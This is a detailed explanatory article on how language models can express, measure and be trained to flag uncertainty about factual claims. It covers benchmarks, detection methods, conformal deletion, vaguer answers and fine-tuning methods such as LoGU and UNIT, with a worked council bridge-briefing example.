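The more recent AA-Omniscience results also show models balancing answering and declining differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its range suggests, these scores limit the models' other rates. Gemini can't have got more than 68% right, so it got at most 14% wrong and gave no definite answer to at least 18%. Claude's index can't be above 54, so it got at least 14% wrong and gave no definite answer to at most 18%. A wrong answer loses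 one point, so the index rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. A larger penalty would favour declining more often.

### The case for expressing doubt

Yona and colleagues conclude that developers should keep adding to what models know, and that models should express whatever uncertainty remains. They call this aim faithful uncertainty, meaning that a response's wording should convey the model's own confidence in each claim.

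Researchers measure the model's own confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how many answers contradict the original. If a model is asked ten times about the footbridge and four of its answers contradict "March 2019", its confidence in that date is 0.6. To measure the confidence its wording conveys, they have a language model estimate how likely the claim would seem to a reader judging by the wording alone. A flat statement might convey a confidence close to 1, leaving a gap of about 0.4, while "probably in March 2019" would leave a smaller one. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap across the claims in a response. When researchers average this score evenly over all levels of confidence, 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

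Suppose a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of ten answers. About six will be right, but the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, so it can avoid the errors only by withholding all ten. If it flags the answers as uncertain instead, the reader can consider all of them as possibilities. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses rather than for knowing everything.

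They also argue that expressing uncertainty faithfully is easier than eliminating errors. A model's output is free of errors only if it matches the world, and the model may not contain the information needed for that. Faithful uncertainty only requires the output to match the model's internal state, which developers can in principle measure and train on.

Faithfulness may be achievable because it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, but readers benefit only if the model's confidence has some connection to whether it is. A model that gives the same wrong inspection date ten times out of ten would be perfectly faithful in stating it without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them.

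Yona and colleagues address three objections, one of which is that work on expressing doubt will take effort away from making models more accurate. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to improve accuracy, and that the two goals support each other. In newer areas, such as understanding images, they expect ordinary improvements in accuracy to go a long way before the main obstacle becomes models' poor ability to tell their correct answers from their wrong ones.

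Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging irritating, especially when they are writing or coding. The reply is that the proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that marks on single details need not get in the way of a long text. This answers the complaint about clutter, but someone who likes confident answers may still choose the chatbot that gives them, even if the other chatbot's doubts are brief and well placed.

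The objection to flagging most relevant to omission is that models may already contain a signal for truth that researchers have not yet learned to read. With a good enough detector, a model could leave out its errors and keep nearly everything else, so it would have little need for flags. Yona and colleagues support the search for such a signal but doubt that a single one covers every obscure fact, because methods for detecting truthfulness have worked on some data and failed on other data. They also argue that developers needn't wait, since usable confidence signals already exist. In the simulation, the detector would have to reach an AUROC of about 0.95 before a model could omit its errors and lose almost no correct claims.

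The doubt that models express without being asked is still a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so hedges carried some information, but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Unhedged answers were right about 60% of the time, well short of the 80% needed to justify an assertion when a false claim loses four points.

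Some of the questions in that study left out essential context, such as which person or place they referred to. A model that answers such a question has to assume one, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of 471 answers stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. A short note such as "assuming you mean the Mill Lane footbridge" would have shown the reader what to check.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

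Omission can come with a statistical guarantee, an advantage that the calculations so far leave out. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, a method that deletes a model's less certain claims until the remaining text has a chosen probability of being free of errors. It uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that set a cut-off from past cases with known answers.

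For the council, a version of the method could work like this:

1. Clerks check every claim in 99 earlier briefings by the same model.
2. For each briefing, they find the lowest confidence cut-off that would have removed all its false claims.
3. They sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. The model deletes every claim in the new briefing that doesn't score above that cut-off.

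If the new briefing is like the old ones, its ideal cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th. In that case, no false claim remains. The method works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only the order of the scores and the clerks' results.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many true claims are deleted, so a blank page would satisfy it. Poor scores lead to more deletions, and so do long texts, because the guarantee covers the whole text. Even if each of 100 claims independently had a 99.9% chance of being true, about one briefing in ten would contain an error. The guarantee also lapses if the new briefing differs from the old ones, for instance because the council switches to another model or asks about a new topic, such as tunnels.

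The model could use the same cut-off to flag claims instead of deleting them. The 90% guarantee would then apply to the unflagged part of the briefing. The manager would keep every true claim, and the absence of a flag would have a definite meaning, which it lacks on Wikipedia. But there might be far more than 30 flags.

Deletion also works poorly for short answers. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* that if an answer makes only one claim, deleting that claim is the same as abstaining.

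### Saying something vaguer

Jiang and colleagues replace a doubtful claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true. For example, if a model is asked for the largest city in the United States, its answer might change from "Los Angeles" to "a coastal city," which is true of New York, the largest by population.

Their method asks a model the same question 100 times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, the method builds wider and wider sets by adding the answers closest in meaning. If the most common answer to a question about a date is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. For each set, the second model writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes the others. The researchers then use questions with known answers to choose how wide the set must be to keep the error rate below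 a chosen limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

One test question asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born. The specific answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The claim became true only when it was widened to such a center anywhere in Ukraine. A vaguer claim can still be false, so the last step is necessary.

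Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA with Meta's small Llama 3 8B model. By answering less specifically, it was right more often than the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% with specific answers. The method also did much better than abstention based on the same 100 samples. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring, which accepted any relevant answer consistent with the truth, however vague. The researchers measured the loss of information separately and found that it grew steadily as the answers became less specific.

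For the footbridge, the vaguer version might read "last had a full inspection between 2017 and 2020". Suppose the model gives the exact date a 60% chance of being right and the range 95%, and that a true range is worth half as much to the manager as a true date. A false claim still loses four points, so the range scores about 0.28 on average. A flag on the exact date scores 0.5 if the manager always checks it, but −0.25 if the manager checks half the time and otherwise accepts it. So the range is better for a reader who can't be relied on to check. It is little use if the manager needs the month to calculate when the next inspection is due.

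### The rules developers publish

AI developers also publish instructions about uncertainty. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The three-action calculation gives the same order. When the reader checks every flag, the outcomes score 1, 1 − k, 0, −k and −c. When a model should hedge depends on the distances between these scores, not just their order. If a hedged wrong answer is almost as harmful as a confident one, the model should decline much more often than if readers reliably catch the error.

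OpenAI's rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, with more explicit warnings when the uncertainty or the stakes were high. OpenAI told models to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless asked. If a significant part of a response was uncertain, the model could put a qualifier beside that part or at the end. A qualifier at the end is harder to act on if it doesn't identify the doubtful claim.

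Some of OpenAI's examples fit the calculation well. One user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". A program can compute this 32-character string, but a model is so unlikely to guess it that leaving it out is better than flagging a guess. OpenAI wanted the model to admit that it wasn't sure and recommend a tool, and treated a wrong hash as a violation even if the model wrote "I believe" before it. Another user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. OpenAI wanted the model to write the poem and add that the user "may want to double check" the count. A flag makes sense because the poem is useful even if a line is wrong, and the syllables are easy to count.

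On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new structure for its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The structure is based on five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the new version as similar overall to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

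Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This is close to faithful uncertainty, which also requires the model's words to match its confidence. OpenAI's ranking was instead based on the result for the user, so it also gave a reason to say nothing rather than make a doubtful guess.

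Models don't always follow such rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could score well overall and still hedge badly.

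## Can a model tell which of its claims are doubtful?

Flags based on doubt save the manager time only if they mark false claims more often than true ones. A program can look for signs of doubt in the probabilities of the model's words, the agreement between its repeated answers, its replies to follow-up questions, its stated confidence, or the activity inside its network. To test any of these signs, researchers need texts in which they already know which claims are false.

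### Splitting a text and labelling its claims

Researchers usually have a language model split the text into claims. The model would turn the footbridge sentence into "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1974" and "The Mill Lane footbridge last had a full inspection in March 2019", repeating the name so that each claim makes sense on its own. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) also limits each claim to 15 words. The split can be incomplete. One example in *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", still combines a date and a place.

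Whole sentences are harder to score than individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and short texts on subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. Between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, but only 35% to 58% of the sentences were, because one sentence often mixes right and wrong details. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.80 for claims, but no method exceeded 0.72 for sentences.

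Next, a language model compares each claim with a reference text, such as the Wikipedia article on the person, and labels it true or false. These labels contain many errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia. It labelled 20 of them as contradicted, but when the researchers checked those 20, they found that Wikipedia contradicted only five. Wikipedia either supported the other 15 or didn't settle them.

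Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested a labeller that could search the web by planting 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. It found 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. At those rates, it would label about 29 claims in the bridge briefing as false, and 13 of them would be true.

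Such mistakes distort the results for confidence signals, because when a model gives a correct claim high confidence and the labeller marks it false, the claim looks like a confident error. In one trivia question that Meyer and colleagues used, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the model's correct answer of eight was marked wrong. After they corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

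### Word probabilities and repeated answers

A model gives each word a probability as it writes. A program can combine the probabilities of the words in a claim into a score, for example by averaging how unexpected each word was. This takes almost no extra computation, although some companies don't give outsiders the probabilities. But a word may have a low probability only because the same fact can be phrased in several ways, so the score mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the fact. Fan and colleagues tested three such scores. Their average AUROCs were between 0.62 and 0.65 on biographies. On LongFact, a set of questions on broader topics, they were between 0.53 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

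Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, regardless of wording. The model answers the same question several times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all groups. Suppose the model gives the footbridge's inspection date as March 2019 six times, May 2018 three times and 2020 once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so a high value suggests doubt. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which the method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

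To check a whole briefing, the model can write ten more versions from the same prompt, and a second program counts how many of them support each claim. If seven versions also give March 2019, the date scores about 0.7. Bouchard and colleagues found that this count was the best method, or within 0.01 of the best, in all ten combinations of model and topic they tested. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and using more than five extra versions added very little. Claims that the other versions leave out also score low, which helped, because counting only contradictions worked less well.

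### Asking the model about its own claims

Agreement between repeated answers can mislead in a long text because each sentence has to fit the ones before it. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gave a historical figure the wrong profession and then invented a life story to match. When they had it write the biography again, it produced much the same story, but when they asked only for the person's profession, its answers varied.

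One method turns each claim into up to three short questions, which the model answers in a new session without seeing the text. A program then checks whether the answers contradict the claim or anything before it, and combines the result with the agreement between five versions of the text. The average AUROC was 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on LongFact. Agreement alone scored 0.83 and 0.72, so the questions added only a little, and they required more than 61,000 short answers for one model's 9,035 claims.

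Bouchard and colleagues had much less success with separate questions, getting AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65. One example of the problem is their claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asked for her profession, a model might say comedian one time and writer the next. Both would be right, but the method treats the variation as doubt. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the answer. Fan and colleagues probably got better results partly because they compared the answers with the claim, not just with each other, and "comedian" doesn't contradict "actor".

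A simpler method is to ask the model for a number stating its confidence in each answer. Meyer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. However, the two models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. On the biographical claims, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88, but only five of those claims were false. With the older models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, stated confidence did worse than agreement.

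The confidence a model reports also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80% confidence. If a council flagged everything below 80%, rewording the prompt would add or remove some flags.

Recent models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Its confidence was at least 90% on nearly every answer, which leaves little room to rank the answers by confidence. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence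 in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 43%, though it was right only 5% of the time. Both studies concern single answers, which are easier to score than the claims in a long briefing.

### Reading the model's activations

While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Obeso and colleagues trained a small detector, known as a probe, on the numbers from one layer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Each detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

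With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model on LongFact, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71. The probe works while the model is writing and needs no extra answers, but it needs access to the model's activations, which users of a closed model don't have. Probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on text from a different model, so a council could run a closed model's briefing through an open model that has a probe.

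Some even higher published results come from HaluEval, a widely used test with a flaw. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on it. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that the test's prompt contains both the right answer and the invented one. A crude comparison of the wording, with no access to the model, scored 0.98.

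Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tried 22 methods on text that models had written freely. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the two detectors trained on labelled examples did well, with AUROCs up to 0.91. On RAGTruth, where a model must stay faithful to documents it is given, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, about the same as guessing. Success at detecting one kind of error is therefore weak evidence that a method will detect another. Obeso and colleagues built their probe to detect invented details, and they warn that it can miss false connections between real ones, such as a real contractor credited with the wrong bridge.

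Some of the newer figures for claims in long texts are below the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in earlier work, and others are above it. None of the long-text figures reaches 0.95, the level at which a model could omit its errors and lose almost no correct claims.

### Errors the model is sure of

All these signals measure the model without checking the claim against the world. Suppose the model learned the wrong date for the footbridge's inspection from a web page. It would give that date a high probability, include it in all ten versions, repeat it when asked separately and state 95% confidence in it. The activations would probably look much like those for a true date, because the model learned both in the same way.

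*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) separates errors the model has learned from errors with three other causes: missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness in word choice, and drifting from the facts while writing. Learned errors usually don't show up as uncertainty, while the other three kinds often do.

In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Abbasli and colleagues tested their claim scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With GPT-4o, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.41, compared with less than 0.01 on ordinary trivia. The scores reflected the model's fluency and confidence in the misconceptions.

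A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it has the right one stored. *HACK* (2025) examined only errors on facts the models had stored, and found that 9% to 43% of them were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that such errors recur across settings and that existing remedies do little against them.

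A trained detector may have an advantage because its labels come from outside the model. It could learn, for example, that citations are often wrong even when the model assigns them high confidence. That would help with categories of claims, but not with a single learned error that the model represents in the same way as a fact. Yona and colleagues argue that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent. They cite an experiment in which models were trained to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but the habit didn't carry over to factual errors. Catching those errors takes a source outside the model, such as the council's records.

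### The briefing with an imperfect detector

Suppose the council uses a detector that marks 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.78, which is typical of the published results. In the briefing, the detector marks 12 of the 20 false claims and 16 of the 80 true ones, 28 in total.

| What the manager does | Checks used | Errors left | True claims kept |
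|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, checks 30 claims at random | 30 | 14 | 80 |
| Flags on 28 claims, checks them all | 28 | 8 | 80 |
| Flags on 28 claims, checks half and accepts the rest | 14 | 14 | 80 |
| Model omits the 28 claims, manager checks nothing | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| Model omits the 28 claims, manager checks 30 others at random | 30 | 4.7 | 64 |

More than half the flags are false alarms, but checking every flagged claim finds twice as many errors as checking 30 claims at random. If the manager checks only half of the flagged claims, the manager finds no more errors than with random checking, but makes 14 checks instead of 30. Using the other 16 checks on unflagged claims would reduce the remaining errors to about 12.

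Omission leaves fewer errors than flagging. It removes the 28 doubtful claims without using any of the manager's time, so all 30 checks can go to the remaining 72 claims, which contain eight errors. The manager finds 3.3 of those on average. But omission also loses 16 true claims. If a true claim adds one point and a check subtracts 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, flagging is better as long as an error subtracts less than about five points. Above that, it is better for the model to omit the doubtful claims and for the manager to check some of the rest. An error in a list of drug doses could easily be that serious.

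Bouchard and colleagues found the same trade-off in real text. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, they deleted about 23 false ones and 27 true ones.

A better detector helps both approaches. Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of invented details while wrongly marking 10% of the real ones. If those rates held for the briefing, the probes would flag 22 claims, 14 of them false. Checking all 22 would leave six errors, and omitting them would remove only eight true claims.

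With the first detector, 8 of the 72 unflagged claims (11%) are false. That is better than the 20% in the whole briefing, but a manager who assumes unflagged claims have been checked will approve all eight.

### Scoring the flags a model writes

The flags discussed so far were placed by a separate program, but a model can also write them itself, as in "I am not sure of this date". Researchers score the flags by precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of claims needing a flag that get one. The detector in the briefing has a precision of 12/28, or 43%, and a recall of 12/20, or 60%. Flags placed at random would have a precision of about 20%, however many there were.

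*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for written flags, with about 4,000 questions that call for a long answer. Models left to write freely cover different facts, which makes their flags hard to compare, so each question lists what to cover. For example, the model must introduce *The Godfather*, including its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The benchmark also covers the same facts in more than 20,000 short questions with known answers.

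The researchers first ask the model each short question five times, and count the fact as unknown to that model if it never answers correctly. They then ask for the long answer and tell the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o labels each fact in the long answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Precision is the share of facts marked uncertain that are unknown to the model, and recall is the share of unknown facts that the model marks as uncertain.

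All ten models, from 2023 and 2024, had a recall below 10%. GPT-4 had the highest recall on long answers, at 6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1%. Precision varied more, ranging from 37% to 58% for the open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and from 8% to 32% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. At GPT-4's rates, a briefing with 20 unknown facts would have about nine flags, one of them correct.

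Prompting and training both raised recall, but they also reduced the share of known facts that the model stated correctly. Training on long answers raised Llama 3 8B's recall from 1% to 41% and lowered that share from 82% to 58%. On short questions, the same model over-flagged severely when shown ten worked examples, each with a confident and an uncertain answer. It marked 92% of the unknown facts as uncertain and stated only 14% of the known ones correctly.

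The benchmark doesn't measure quite what the manager needs. It counts a fact as known if the model gets it right once in five tries, so flagging a date that the model usually gets wrong can count as a mistake. It counts a fact as unknown if the model gets it wrong every time, even if the model is entirely sure of its answer. A model that relies on its own doubt won't flag these confident errors, which lowers its recall.

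### Do the words mean the same thing each time?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be useful, as long as it always used the word at the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. They collected the sentences in which a model used a phrase such as "I think", estimated its confidence in each from repeated answers, and took the average as the model's confidence level for that phrase. They treated sentences with no hedge as a separate category.

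The levels were close together. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation averaged 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, although the models' confidence in single sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. The levels also shifted between subjects. A level measured for GPT-5 on one set was off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set, and by 0.26 for questions from another set.

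The order of the phrases seemed steadier, but most of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rankings in different sets had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the figure fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3 32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The manager could learn something from the presence of a hedge, but not much from whether the word is "probably" or "possibly", so a single plain flag would lose little information.

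If most of the information lies in whether a claim is hedged, hedging every claim removes that information. A model that does this can still look well calibrated. Researchers commonly measure calibration error by grouping claims with similar stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true, and averaging the gaps. The model that rated all 100 claims in the briefing at 80% has only one group, and its calibration error is zero because 80% of those claims are true.

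Now suppose it writes "about 57% likely" beside the 28 claims that the first detector marked and "about 89% likely" beside the other 72. Of the 28, 16 are true, and of the 72, 64 are true, so the calibration error is again almost zero. But a manager with time for 28 checks would find 12 errors by checking the claims labeled 57%, and only between five and six on average if every claim were labeled 80%.

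This also happens with real models. Abbasli and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to Llama 3.1 8B's confidence scores on trivia questions, which reduced the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.013. But the corrected scores had an AUROC of 0.495, so using them to decide which answers to check would have been no better than choosing at random.

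## How can examples teach a model to write flags?

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot partly through supervised fine-tuning. They collect questions with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more likely, so it picks up their tone, length and layout. It might also learn to write flags from examples that place them well, but the usual examples teach it to assert.

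### Why ordinary examples teach assertion

Good example answers are full of detail, some of it too obscure for the model to have learned in pretraining. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe an answer from LIMA, a set of carefully written examples, that cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the statement that glial cells migrate in the brain. A model that doesn't know the paper learns little about brain research from one example, but it can learn that a statement about biology should come with a surname and a year. It may then write a plausible but false citation on another subject.

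*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more as they learn them. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If those examples gave a date, the model tends to give a date, so examples that said "I don't know" should make it more likely to write that instead.

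Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how much the unfamiliar facts matter. They took 3,468 questions with human-written answers and tested whether a small pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, knew each factual claim in the answers. For each claim, the model answered five short questions twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a matching answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. The model didn't know roughly a fifth of the claims.

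The researchers then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The ordinary answers contained only known factual claims in one set, only unknown ones in another, and equal numbers of both in the third. After training on known claims, the model refused 214 of 500 requests for a biography, and Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the biographies it did write. After training on unknown claims, it refused only four requests, and Wikipedia supported 39.1% of its claims. The mixed set gave almost the same result, with 13 refusals and 39.5% of claims supported.

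All three sets contained 302 refusals, so examples of refusing had little effect when the other answers showed the model asserting things it didn't know. Adding a few flagged answers to an ordinary training set might fail for the same reason.

### LoGU: turning errors into expressions of doubt

UNCLE, the benchmark for written flags, followed an earlier training method called LoGU, short for long-form generation with uncertainty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, build the examples from the model's own mistakes:

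1. The model writes a long answer, such as a biography.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each one against Wikipedia or search results.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as expressions of doubt. "Kang Ji-hwan was born on March 16, 1982" becomes "I do not know when Kang Ji-hwan was born."
4. It reassembles the claims into a fluent text.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the new answers.
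6. They train it again on pairs of better and worse answers.

The rewriting in step 3 removes the date, so the reader has nothing to check. The result is an acknowledged omission rather than a flag. Some rewritten claims do keep their content, as in "It is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure."

To keep the text readable, LoGU limits doubts to 20% of the claims in a training answer, or one doubt for every four true claims. The bridge briefing would just meet this limit, because its 80 true claims allow 20 doubts, one for each error. A biography with 18 true and 28 false claims would get only four doubts. The training answer would silently leave out the other 24 false claims, so LoGU teaches a model both to announce omissions and to make them silently.

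Step 6 uses three versions of each answer. The best is the corrected answer and the next best is the original. In the worst, GPT-4o has turned true claims into doubts and left false ones as flat statements. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of these versions. For an answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability before this stage. Training minimises

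−log σ(β[r(better answer) − r(worse answer)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The model becomes more likely to write the better answer relative to the worse one, so this stage penalises doubt in the wrong place.

The two main measures are factual accuracy, the share of plainly stated claims that are true, and uncertainty accuracy, the share of expressed doubts that are justified. A doubt is justified if the model answers wrongly when asked a short question about the same detail. Vague doubts, such as being unsure about someone's early life, earn no credit.

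On biographies, Mistral 7B had a factual accuracy of 38.8% before training and 43.6% with the best of four prompting methods. It reached 54.5% after fine-tuning and 65.4% after the preference stage. Llama 3 8B rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, although fine-tuning alone (58.5%) did worse than the best prompt (60.6%). After both stages, 80.7% of Mistral's flags and 70.9% of Llama's were justified.

The average number of claims in Mistral's answers shows what the gain in accuracy cost:

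| Test set | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after | Doubts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu (subjects from chatbot conversations) | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model lost about five true claims and 21 false ones, a good trade for almost any reader. On LongFact, it lost 6.6 true claims to remove about 2.5 errors. If a true claim earns one point and a doubt earns nothing, the LongFact trade is worthwhile only when an error is penalized by more than about 2.7 points.

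Uncertainty accuracy also varied, from 80.7% on biographies to 54.6% on LongFact. The biography figure is higher partly because about 61% of Mistral's biographical claims were false before training, compared with only 14% of its LongFact claims. Even doubts placed at random in the biographies would often have been justified.

Training made the doubts more specific. Prompted models tended to express doubt about a person's life in general, while 39% of the trained Llama model's doubts in biographies were about dates and similar details. Raters found the answers most helpful with the 20% limit, and less helpful and less fluent at 60%.

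### Cutting doubtful claims or listing them

UNIT, a training method from Wu and colleagues, has two versions that allow a direct comparison between leaving out uncertain claims and flagging them. Both begin with human-written answers and measure how uncertain the model is about each claim. For each word, a program checks which of the likely alternatives keep the claim's meaning and which contradict it. In the footbridge sentence, "May" in place of "March" would contradict the claim, while another way of writing March would not. The word's score is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its word scores.

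The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty count as doubtful. UNIT-cut removes them from the training answers. UNIT-ref leaves the answers as they are and lists the doubtful claims at the end. If there are more than ten, it instead adds a general statement that the model isn't confident about most of the answer.

The table shows results on biographies after training on all of LFRQA, a set of long answers to questions in areas such as finance and medicine. To measure informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA, ignoring whether the claims were true. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties.

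| Model | Training answers | True claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 50.2% | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Doubtful claims cut | 70.5% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Doubtful claims listed | 49.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 49.6% | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Doubtful claims cut | 54.4% | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Doubtful claims listed | 44.9% | 36.0 |

Cutting raised the share of true claims in all 16 combinations of model and training data, by 1 to 21 points. Llama's answers became less informative in every comparison, but Qwen's became more informative in 11 of 16. Across all the combinations, adding a list had no statistically significant effect on either measure.

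The researchers scored the answers without the list, so its value depends on whether it points to the errors. They measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims that are on the list and the share of true claims that are not. A random list scores 50%, and UNIT-ref's lists scored between 50% and 55%. Suppose a list for the bridge briefing scores 54% and includes 16 of the 80 true claims. It would then include five or six of the 20 errors. A manager who checked every claim on the list would find only about one more error than by checking the same number of claims at random.

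The models had learned to report their own uncertainty better than this suggests. The lists had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 72% when measured against the uncertainty scores instead of the truth. But the scores themselves predicted errors poorly, and would have reached a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 66% even with the best possible threshold.

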